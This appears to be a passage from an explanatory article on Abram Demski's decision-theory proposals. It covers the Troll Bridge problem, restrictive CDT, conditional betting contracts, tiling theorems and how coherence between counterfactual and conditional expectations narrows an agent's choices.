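Without the proof, the conditional expectation stays at 10 too. The two expectations come apart only within the supposition in step 1.

A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski thinks this makes the problem uninteresting, because followers of EDT don't cross and the troll punishes anyone who departs from EDT. Nobody can cross safely, so staying isn't foolish.

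A commenter argued that the agent must reason about counterfactuals somehow, and if its method resembles logic, a troll could punish crossing when that method is inconsistent. The circular proof would then return inside the method. Demski replied that the method can be too weak to support the proof, since counterfactuals needn't obey much logic. But he agreed the concern is serious, because an agent might learn something like logic and become vulnerable again.

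### The missing construction and theorems

Demski had not constructed a restrictive agent. One option was to find further axioms, and the other was to use a new kind of conditional bet. Normally, a bet on A given B combines a bet on "A and B" with a hedge that refunds the stake if B is false. A proof that B rules out A makes the combination worthless at once. Demski wanted a single contract that only experience could make worthless. Conditional probability would then no longer be treated as a ratio, even when B has a positive probability, and the agent would probably still need the chicken rule. He later sketched such a contract but admitted it looked like a hack.

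He also listed theorems he would like to see. Some, about learning, would show that an agent that experiments only when it seems worthwhile ends up with accurate counterfactuals, provided that no mistake is irreversible and the agent gets enough information about its utility. For permissive CDT, he expected to have to exclude Newcomb-like problems as well, but he hoped to drop that condition for restrictive CDT.

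Other theorems concern self-trust, which researchers call tiling. An agent tiles if it would choose to keep its decision procedure rather than rewrite it. Eisenstat's tiling theorem excluded Newcomb-like problems, where a permissive agent may want to rewrite itself to take one box. Demski suspected that a restrictive agent would not want to. The theorem also requires feedback about acts the agent didn't take, which an agent can't observe on its own, although a human supervisor could provide some.

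*CDT=EDT=UDT* suggests another source of feedback. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that learns from experience never sees itself take both boxes when the large one is full, so its initial beliefs about doing so can persist unchanged. But it could simulate what it would do on seeing a full box, and notice that whenever the answer is "take both", it finds the large box empty. Demski couldn't turn this idea into a working algorithm.

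As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a construction of restrictive CDT or a proof of these theorems for it. One reader described a theory that he believed could handle Troll Bridge and cooperate with copies, but it had no results on learning or tiling. Even a complete theory would not make an agent pay in counterfactual mugging, which Demski regards as a separate problem about updatelessness.

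### How far coherence narrows the choice

If counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree, some thin counterfactuals are better than others. Take the agent that knows the coin shows tails but is 99 per cent sure that it will guess heads. If it holds "guess differs from coin" fixed, its counterfactual value for guessing tails is 0.01, while the conditional value is 1. A bookie can therefore sell it a ticket that is worth about 0.01 beforehand and seems worthless while it chooses. If it holds the coin fixed, the two values agree. This ranking doesn't depend on any one agent's goals, because few agents want to give a bookie something and get nothing in return.

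The ranking disappears once the agent is certain of its guess. If it is certain to guess heads, a ticket on guessing tails has no value, and both rules are coherent. The same happens when an agent has worked out its own output. Separate counterfactual beliefs have an advantage over conditional probabilities here, because the agent can keep what it learned in earlier rounds when the ratio defining the conditional probability becomes 0/0. In a new problem, its answer depends on the beliefs it started with.

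Even agents that face the same problem repeatedly may keep different counterfactuals. Demski's account permits an agent to cross the troll's bridge but doesn't require it to. An agent that starts out convinced that crossing would yield −10 may think the experiment isn't worth the expected loss. It then never crosses, so it never sees the bridge hold, yet it violates none of the constraints Demski has stated.
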